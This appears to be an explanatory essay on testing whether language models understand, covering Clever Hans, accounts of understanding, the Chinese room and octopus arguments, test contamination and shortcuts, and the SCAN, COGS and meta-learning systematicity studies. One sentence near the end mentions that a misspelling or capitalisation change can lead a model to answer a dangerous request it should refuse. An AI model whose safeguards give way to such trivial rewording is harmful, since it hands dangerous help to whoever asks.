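# Using cognitive science to test whether language models understand

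## What it means to say a model understands, and what a test can show

To test whether a language model understands anything, researchers often borrow tests from cognitive science, the study of how people and other animals think. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, usually with further training to follow instructions. The tests include stories about characters with mistaken beliefs, analogies between strings of letters, logic puzzles and sentences with complicated grammar. Psychologists and linguists designed many of them for adults or children. They disagree about what a model's score means, and interpreting tests of understanding was already difficult before computers existed.

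In 1904 Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Mr. von Osten, asked a question and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof, whether it was a sum, a date or the number on a card. A commission looked for tricks that year and found none. Hans could perform even when his owner was away.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the control that discredited the horse's apparent abilities. He asked Hans questions when nobody present knew the answer. Assistants held up cards with numerals so that only Hans could see them. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing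 the totals. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to rule out fatigue as the cause of the failures.

Hans was evidently taking the answer from the people around him. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both, so discomfort does not explain the drop. Questioners were unknowingly cueing him with their heads. They bent slightly forward after asking, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk when the taps reached the right number. Once Pfungst had spotted these movements, he could steer the horse by making them and spoil its answers by holding still.

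An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly misled everyone. Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had succeeded. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual signal.

The horse could have been tapping out correct answers by adding or by watching the questioner. No number of ordinary demonstrations could have shown which, because the horse would succeed either way. Pfungst had to find a situation in which the two explanations predicted different results.

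### How a language model answers a test question

A language model's answers have more possible explanations to separate, because of how the model produces them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the process. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from the earlier text into each token's vector, so that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. Training on enormous quantities of text adjusts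 the numbers inside the layers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers usually train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's ratings of its answers. For a reasoning model, they also train it to write out intermediate steps before the answer.

The grader sees only the model's output. The model may answer correctly because its layers work the problem out, because its training text contained a near-copy of the question, or because some word in the question happens to go with the right answer.

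Keller and Eisenmann think some critics are wrong to infer that a language model cannot have the machinery to understand just because its training rewards only prediction. They point out that evolution favours only survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery, but it leaves open what machinery any particular model has.

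### What "understands" could refer to

Claims that language models understand tend to be vaguer than the claims Hans's admirers made about him. To make them more precise, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose in *Machine understanding* that every such claim has the form "system S understands target T", and that both S and T must be specified. The question "Do language models understand language?" specifies neither. S could be language models as a class (a "base system"), one particular trained model, a trained model with access to tools or the internet (an "embedded system"), or a model together with the person who prompts it (a "distributed system"). T could be English syntax, the meanings of words, or anxiety.

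The verb "understands" is harder to define. Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two families. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing understood depend on one another, which researchers often call a world model. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do, such as predict, solve problems, explain, and cope with unfamiliar cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use suggests an ability-based account, since someone who can use "bottle" properly in all sorts of contexts would then understand the word, whatever is going on in their head.

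Either account can include further requirements. One is a causal history in which strawberries, for example, must have played a suitable part in producing a system's representations or abilities for it to understand them, perhaps through photographs or people who had eaten some. Another is experience. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, about a girl of 13 whose mother says the girl doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she knows the word.

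From these distinctions they build a procedure in five steps:

1. Specify the system, and the level at which the claim is about it.
2. Specify the target, since a system may understand one aspect of a subject and not another.
3. Choose an account of understanding, with any requirements of history or experience.
4. Check the evidence against that account and against the scope of the claim. Decide whether it constitutes understanding or only supports an inference to it, and narrow S or T if the claim outruns it.
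5. Answer the question: does S understand T?

Applied to Clever Hans, the procedure gives different results depending on what counts as the system S. Let T be addition, and treat understanding as an ability. If S is the horse alone, his 3 right answers out of 31 when the questioner didn't know the total are strong evidence that he didn't understand addition. But the horse and a questioner who knew the total formed a distributed system, which gave the right sum 29 times out of 31. The audience watched the pair and credited the horse. People can make a similar mistake when they reword a prompt until a model gets the answer right and then report that the model can do the problem.

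### A table and a formula

How much hangs on the third step is easiest to see in an example that Chen and colleagues made up. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, holds a table of recorded observations: so far in one second, so far in two. On a certain test it gives the right distance for 83% of the inputs. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance from Newton's laws:

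d = ½ × g × t²

Here d is distance, t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. EQUATION gets only 76% on the same test because its formula leaves out the effect of air friction, which the table's entries include. Which of the two understands falling objects more deeply?

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts and still disagree. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he or she thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, so a higher score is more understanding. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it contains the dependence of distance on the square of time, which is at best implicit in the table. Dr Decode thinks understanding is a matter of internal structure, and that the score is only a symptom of it, and a misleading one here. More trials on the same test would not resolve their disagreement.

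An ability-based account need not support Dr Benchmark's view, though. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the relevant ability includes handling new cases, only EQUATION has it, and a tester can discover this without looking inside either system. Requiring a causal history complicates the comparison. If the table's entries are real measurements, LOOK-UP has a direct tie to objects falling through air, and perhaps it understands something narrow about them, but "LOOK-UP understands gravity" would still be far too generous. Requiring experience doesn't readily settle whether either system understands.

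In practice, most AI researchers are closer to Dr Decode than their leaderboards suggest. Someone who reports a good score on a few hundred reasoning problems wants to say something about reasoning, not just about those problems. So even on an ability-based account, the score is usually evidence of an ability wider than the test, and how much wider is a judgement call. If EQUATION does well on objects in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? Looking inside the model can help answer that, but a structure that researchers can detect may have no effect on what the model does. People would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if that person keeps misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed that they had represented the law.

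### The Chinese room and the octopus

Two well-known arguments are meant to show that a system could give many or even all of the right answers and understand nothing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets out both arguments and the main replies.

The philosopher John Searle published the first in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. Questions in Chinese come in, the person follows the rules, and fluent answers go out. The person understands none of it, and Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. According to the "Systems Reply", the person is only one component, and the whole system of person, rulebook and room does understand Chinese.

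*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this reply is too weak because it gives no way to locate the understanding in the system or measure it. Searle can always answer that this isn't *real* understanding, which he ultimately ties to the causal powers of biological neurons. The paper instead focuses on what the rulebook would have to contain. Someone outside the room could ask, in Chinese, for 7,823 + 4,567 or any other sum. Because there are infinitely many sums, a finite list of stored answers would not be enough, so the book must contain a method of adding. This groups the room with EQUATION rather than LOOK-UP. The argument is a good answer to anyone who pictures the rulebook as a very thick phrasebook, but it is weaker against Searle, whose argument was about following rules of any kind, including rules for addition.

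The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the second argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus listens in, learns which words tend to occur together, and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it cannot help, because it has never had any access to the world the words are about. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it grows.

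Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that people often refer to things they have never come across. Anyone can talk about the Andromeda galaxy, for example, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model that learns from that community's writing may inherit the reference too. Critics of this reply insist that a proper connection to the world takes perception and action, or an intention to communicate. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether meaning needs reference at all. On their view, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text contains in abundance. This view fits "prime number" more easily than "strawberry". *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained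 only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense and 49% disagreed.

Some of these claims can be tested, such as the prediction in the octopus story that a system of this kind will break down when the conversation turns to an unfamiliar emergency. Sound advice about bears from a text-only model would count against that prediction, although the model has an advantage over the octopus. Its training text includes accounts by people who have met bears, while the octopus had only two islanders' conversations to learn from. The advice would not show whether meaning requires contact with the world, because that is a question about what meaning is. Test scores also cannot settle whether understanding requires experience, or whether Dr Benchmark or Dr Decode has the right idea of understanding. Searle's room is the most extreme case, because he designed its answers to look just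 like a Chinese speaker's, so any test of them would give the same result whether he is right or wrong.

A behavioural test can still do what Pfungst's did, and rule out an explanation that predicts the wrong behaviour.

### How a score can mislead

A test can easily make a system look more or less able than it is. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion under particular conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics, and the usual reference is his 1965 work. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that comparing people with machines requires the same distinction, because the two work under different constraints. He takes research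 on infants as his model. Babies know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides it. They drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

An obstacle to performance does not always explain a failure. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never speak English, perhaps only because they lack the vocal tract for it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Since signing does not require a vocal tract, his failure makes it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying competence.

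Such obstacles are auxiliary demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A common one is the answer format. A model without instruction training may fail a question about a character's mistaken belief because it cannot reply in the required form. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions may still show that it has the competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) is about fair comparison of this kind. The bias includes dismissing an ability because a model does not have it in the human way, and holding models to a standard that people would not meet.

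A test can also overstate what a model understands. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and a test that has it for people may lack it for machines. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, lists exams written for humans as one source of this problem, because they rest on assumptions about the test-taker that may not be true of a machine. For example, a law graduate's high score on the bar exam is decent evidence of legal understanding, because people who score well tend to have relevant experience and the ability to handle cases the exam didn't cover. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues observe that it has no legal experience and may not have the same capacity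 to generalise.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on a riddle and its solution can return the solution the way LOOK-UP returns a distance. Keller and Eisenmann think GPT-4's training data probably included published tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched or beat human scores on some of these tests. Even if the training data contains no exact copy of a question, a model can piece together an answer from similar questions without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

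A shortcut is a cue or method that yields right answers without the ability being tested. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a clear example from a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives an argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The solver then picks the statement consistent with it: grand theft auto is a felony, or grand theft auto is not a felony. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, came close to human scores. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right choice. They altered the items to remove these cues, as the large blinders had done for Hans, and BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

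Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that this may be a general problem. Models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers can pick up correlations too intricate for people to notice, and perhaps any test contains enough of them to allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. The worry is reasonable, but it isn't enough to refute a result, since one can suppose a hidden cue behind any success. Pfungst and the researchers who altered BERT's test found the cue, removed it and recorded the drop in performance. Until someone has done that for a given result, the suspicion is a reason to run another control. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether correlations that gave a model abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding should still be called a "shortcut". It is hard to see why they should be on an ability-based account, while on a model-based account the answer depends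 on what those correlations amount to inside the network.

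## Recombining known words in the SCAN and COGS tests

Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and used it to argue that the human mind is not a neural network. About thirty years later, researchers built on this idea with two tests, SCAN and COGS, which check whether a network can handle new combinations of words it has already learned. A system that only stores answers, like the LOOK-UP table of falling distances, should fail them.

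### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist may know how to ask for the station in Hungarian and have no idea how to ask for the hotel, but native speakers don't have gaps like that. The argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is as systematic as language. Nobody can think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John.
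2. This can't be a coincidence, because it holds for everyone and probably for animals too.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. A neural network consists of units that excite or inhibit one another. It could contain a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", since nothing about having one requires having the other.

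They concluded that a theory of parts and rules predicts systematicity, while a theory on which the mind is just a network leaves it unexplained. Some critics rejected the premise and replied that people are less systematic than this, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to a network that implements a system of symbols, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. But then the symbols would explain thought, and the network would only be how they are implemented. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one. One network with a good test score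 would not resolve the dilemma, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why networks should turn out systematic at all.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky challenged the step about units. A network can spread a thought over many units, and the resulting vector can have structure. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) assigned a vector to each word and to each role a word can play. To put a word in a role, he multiplied every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. He then added up the results for the whole sentence.

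This example uses made-up numbers and leaves out the verb. John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). The role of lover is (1, 1), and the role of loved is (1, −1).

- John as lover is (1, 1, 2, 2), and Mary as loved is (3, −3, 1, −1). They add up to (4, −2, 3, 1), which represents "John loves Mary".
- Mary as lover is (3, 3, 1, 1), and John as loved is (1, −1, 2, −2). They add up to (4, 2, 3, −1), which represents "Mary loves John".

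To find the lover in the first sentence, we multiply each pair of numbers by the lover vector, add the products, and halve the sum: (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is John. Smolensky shows that this recovery is exact as long as the structure isn't too big for the network, and that a whole phrase can fill a role in a larger structure.

Fodor was not persuaded, and subtitled his reply "Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work" (Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*). He and his allies objected that John's vector is not literally a part of (4, −2, 3, 1), so it cannot cause anything there. That objection seems weak if the network can recover John's vector whenever it is needed. But the recipe also fails to meet the older demand. It shows that a network can represent structure, but not that one trained on examples will learn to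 do so. That depends on what networks learn, which researchers can test.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN for this purpose. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, made from 13 words, and the network must translate each into a sequence drawn from six actions. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left":

- "After" means that the second half comes first.
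- "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
- "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.

The correct output is these eleven actions in order. Someone who knows what each word contributes can work out any command this way, including ones they have never seen.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch, with no earlier exposure to English. These networks read a command one word at a time and then output the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

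| Split | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80%, chosen at random | The remaining 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that take up to 22 actions | Those that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| Held-out "turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Held-out "jump" | "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

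The high score on the random split required surprisingly little training. One network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. But the test commands were not very new. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every test command without an "and" or "after" also appeared in the training data, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join halves it had already been trained on.

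The "jump" result is the sort of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. The network had practised "run twice" and "walk twice", and about a tenth of its training was "jump" by itself, yet it couldn't do "jump twice". To see why, Lake and Baroni compared the network's vectors for different commands. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, "run" scored 0.73 with "look", while the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them didn't carry over. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) gives the same explanation, and its experiments strengthen Lake and Baroni's conclusion.

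"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left". Even so, in a typical run, the network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". This error is strange because a person who understood the longer command would presumably understand the shorter one.

The "jump" test may have been unfair to the network. A person reading it knows that "jump" is a verb like "walk", but the network had seen it only as an arbitrary symbol on its own, and nothing in the training data showed that it would combine as "walk" does. Lake and Baroni accept this point, and they retrained the network with some longer "jump" commands included. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with 8 such commands in training, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The network could learn the pattern, but only gradually, and a learner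 with a rule for "twice" would not need dozens of examples to apply it to one more verb. Lake and Baroni expected people to find the task easy but had no human scores for comparison.

The length split has a different problem. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so all commands of that form are missing from training. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80% of the test commands contain such a command, so a low score may reflect this missing pattern more than length. A network with rules for "around" and "thrice" would still have handled these commands, so failing on them is still a failure to recombine. Part of the difficulty was stopping at the right point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

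Doing well on SCAN is also less impressive than it looks. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to turn actions back into commands. They found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

### COGS

SCAN covers a tiny part of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, designed a broader test in which a network translates English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that spell out who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct output is:

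`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

This describes an eating event, x2, in which a hedgehog, x1, ate the cake, x4. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". The model's output must match the target exactly.

The training set has about 24,000 examples with deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Kim and Linzen trained three types of network from scratch, including a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. All three got 96% to 99% right on new sentences that didn't involve the gaps. On sentences that did, the transformer averaged 35% and the two recurrent networks averaged 32% and 16%. Retraining the same network from a different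 random starting point often moved its score by several points.

These averages combine two abilities. Lexical generalisation means putting a known word into a known structure where it has not appeared before, as with the hedgehog. Structural generalisation means understanding a new structure. In training, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" occurs only as an object, but the test uses such phrases as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Training sentences also have at most two levels of nesting, while the test includes sentences with three to twelve. "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" has three.

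On the structural cases, the networks scored at or near zero. They failed even at three to five levels of nesting, which people can follow, as well as at twelve, which most people could not. In 90% of their errors on deeper nesting, they ended the output too early. Raising the number of training examples for each held-out word from 1 to 100 improved results on the lexical cases but not on the structural ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill in fixed templates, which is much less than Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by grasping how a sentence fits together.

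Only 3 of the 21 kinds of gap are structural, so a network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or about 86%. A network with a lower score could also lack any structural generalisation.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a network could interpret a sentence correctly but lose the point for how it wrote the answer. The logical notation is therefore an auxiliary demand. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of this notation that strongly affect results, and argues that they undermine COGS as a test of whether networks can work out meanings.

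### How researchers solved SCAN

By 2022 several methods had reached near-perfect scores on SCAN. They differ in how much of the solution came from the researchers.

Jonathan Gordon and colleagues changed the network's design to give it a property called permutation equivariance, which means that if "jump" replaces "walk" in a command, the output changes by the same replacement. Kim and Linzen note that this network solved all the held-out-word tests. But those tests were checking whether a network treats verbs as interchangeable, and the designers had built that in. The result supports Smolensky because it shows that a network can work this way. It gives no reason to expect the same of networks without that design.

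Others added training data, for example by recombining pieces of existing commands. If the new data includes "jump twice", then "jump twice" is no longer a new combination, and the generalising comes from the rule used to make the data. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) observes that the methods with near-perfect scores depend either on this kind of extra data or on drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work at scale. Meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, has passed 70% on the hardest SCAN and COGS splits.

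Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prompted code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with no further training. They first gave the model 8 examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones. For example, "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". Then they gave it 14 examples of translations and had it translate the pieces in order, adding each answer to the prompt before the next piece. The model got 99.7% right on the length split, compared with 16.2% when it had the same translation examples but didn't split the commands.

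The prompts gave the model a lot of help. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains that 8 examples are enough to teach the splitting because SCAN's grammar has only about 20 rules. Zhou and colleagues also chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every kind of command, and let the model write "LOOK" * 2 for a script to expand afterwards. But the prompts don't fully explain the result, because an earlier model, code-davinci-001, reached only 60.7% with the same method. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, even though SCAN was public, because a model that had memorised the answers should not have needed the splitting.

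In Chen and colleagues' terms, the system that solved SCAN was the model together with its prompts. The model itself applied rules reliably after seeing a few examples of them. The networks of 2017 couldn't do that, but doing so is easier than finding the rules without help.

### Newer models on the old tests

The scores above are old, and most come from small networks trained on no other text. Models trained on much of the web do better on SCAN, though less evenly than one might expect. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that, when chat models were given some examples and answered directly, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got 91.9% on SCAN and 30.8% on COGS, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82.9% and 25.3%. Asking for reasoning before the answer often lowered scores, and cut DeepSeek-V3's COGS score to 14.0%.

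In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) instead trained two smaller language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, on the tests' own training sets.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.4% |
| SCAN, held-out "turn left" | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 82.1% |

On both SCAN splits, these models did worse than the best small network of 2017. Fu and Liu found that such models tend to fall back on patterns common in the training set. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models only for their final answers, raised the length scores to at most 23.4% and 22.7%, and the COGS scores to about 83% or 84%. It mainly improved the models' first answers. Given many attempts, models without reinforcement learning found the right answer about as often, so the training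 probably brought out an ability they already had.

COGS scores depend heavily on how a model is tested. Llama-3.1-8B scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, but it had been trained on thousands of examples of the notation, while DeepSeek-V3 had to learn it from a prompt. The gap is therefore not evidence that Llama-3.1-8B understands English sentences better. Its score of 84% is also below the 86% that a model could reach without solving any structural cases.

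Outside these tests, large models look much more systematic. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, who co-created SCAN, say that talking to one does not suggest the piecemeal mind that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. They mention a model that wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They also list lapses, such as when a misspelling or a change in capitalisation leads a model to answer a dangerous request it should refuse. They think a gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever.

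### What "held out" can mean now

Lake and Baroni chose all of their network's training data, so they knew it did not include "jump twice". Nobody can say the same of a model trained on the web. When Fu and Liu hold out a command, they exclude it only from the final round of training. The model's earlier training data already included "turn left" many times, and "hedgehog" as both subject and object. The link between a phrase and SCAN's action codes or COGS's formulas may still be new to the model. But a correct answer for "The baby liked the hedgehog" is poor evidence that the model can extend a word from one role to another, since it may never have had to.

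Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, attributes this to how developers build models. With enough training data, a model rarely gets input unlike its training data, so it has less need to generalise. But no dataset can contain every sentence, and researchers can check for novelty directly when the training text is available. Griffiths and colleagues cite one such comparison, which found that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. This is good evidence that GPT-2 was recombining and not copying, at least for grammar, but it doesn't show that the sentences made sense.

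When the training text is not available, testers can make up the rules themselves. *COGITAO* (2025) does this with pictures, asking models to apply combinations of operations, such as moving a shape up and rotating it. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did reasonably well on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. Models also did better when the operations had descriptive names, such as "rotate90", than when they had codes like "t2". A descriptive name lets a model use what it learned about rotation in training, which is prior knowledge that a held-out test should exclude. With a code, the model has to work out what "t2" does and then combine it with other operations, and it may fail at either step. To tell which, a tester would first need to check that the model can apply each code on its own.

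## Lake and Baroni's trained network and the dispute over systematicity

A test made of invented words, such as "blicket", can be equally new to a person and to a network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used such words to compare people and networks directly, which their SCAN experiments had not done. They concluded that an ordinary network can be as systematic as people if it gets the right practice, and that this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested one of Lake and Baroni's networks on new questions and reached the opposite conclusion.

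### A language of seven words

Each language in the study has four words for coloured discs and three words that do something to the discs named around them. In one that Lake and Baroni print in their supplement, "dax" is yellow, "fep" is red, "blicket" is pink and "gazzer" is green. The other three words have to be worked out from examples like these:

| Instruction | Discs |
|---|---|
| blicket wif | pink pink pink |
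| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| blicket zup fep | pink red pink |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink |
| blicket wif kiki fep | red pink pink pink |

"Wif" means "three times". "Zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first. "Kiki" means "after", so the output for whatever follows it comes first.

There are 14 examples in all, and "gazzer" appears in only one of them, by itself, much as "jump" did in SCAN. All ten test questions use it. "Gazzer wif" is easy: green green green. The hardest is probably "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif":

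1. "Gazzer zup fep" gives green red green.
2. "Dax wif" gives yellow yellow yellow.
3. "Kiki" puts the second group before the first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green.

That is six discs, and no example has more than four.

Lake and Baroni gave this task to 25 people online, with the words and colours shuffled for each person. The participants learned one rule at a time and then combinations, and the examples stayed on the screen. They got 80.7% of the answers exactly right, and 72.5% of those that were longer than any example. Someone guessing at a two-disc answer would be right 2.8% of the time. These scores leave out five people who failed attention checks, and answers from anyone who could not reproduce the examples. These exclusions seem fair if the aim is to find out what people can do when they pay attention.

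The mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave one disc per word, as if "wif" were another colour. They also tended to keep the discs in the order of the words, ignoring the reversal. When 29 other people guessed the meaning of instructions without any examples, most showed the same habits, and nearly all gave each instruction a different answer.

### Practice on 100,000 languages

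The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 languages of this kind, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each question, the network received the examples and the question as one string, and training made it more likely to produce the correct discs. "Dax" might be a colour in one language and a rule in another, so to do well the network had to work out the word's meaning from the examples each time. Lake and Baroni call this training method meta-learning for compositionality. They kept the language from the human experiment out of the training set and froze the network's numbers before the test.

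The best run got all ten questions right when it always gave its most probable answer. When the program instead picked answers in proportion to their probability, it scored 82.4%, close to the human 80.7%. This match is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training, at about the rate people made them. The perfect score is better evidence of ability, although it came from the best of ten runs, which averaged 92.9%.

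Lake and Baroni also tried GPT-4, which got 58% at best, with all ten questions asked together and everything sorted from short to long. Asking the questions one at a time lowered the score to 39%, and putting everything in random order lowered it to 14%. Adding five practice languages to the prompt didn't help. The comparison favours the small network, which was trained on 100,000 such languages and could do nothing else. But people also did better than GPT-4, with no practice languages at all, and that is stronger evidence against it. The result is from 2023, though, and Lake and Baroni expected that later models might improve. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* reports that this sort of generalisation also emerges in language models trained on large amounts of text, without the targeted practice.

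### New questions in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best of the networks trained only on correct answers, so imitation of human mistakes cannot explain its errors. They kept Lake and Baroni's examples but asked 100 new questions, trying each one with every possible assignment of words to colours and rules. The network solved 51 of the questions under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

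The 25 total failures may not be the worst result, because some of the new questions could have more than one reasonable reading, and a network that consistently chose the unintended one would score zero. Woydt and colleagues distinguish such errors, which come from applying a wrong assumption throughout, from erratic ones. The 24 questions with mixed results are harder to excuse. Changing which word means "green" doesn't change the structure of the question, so anyone following rules should do equally well before and after.

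Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one question that the network struggled with. In the language above, it would be "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", and the correct answer is green green green red green red. The network had no trouble with "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which differs by one word. They compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but is stumped by "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

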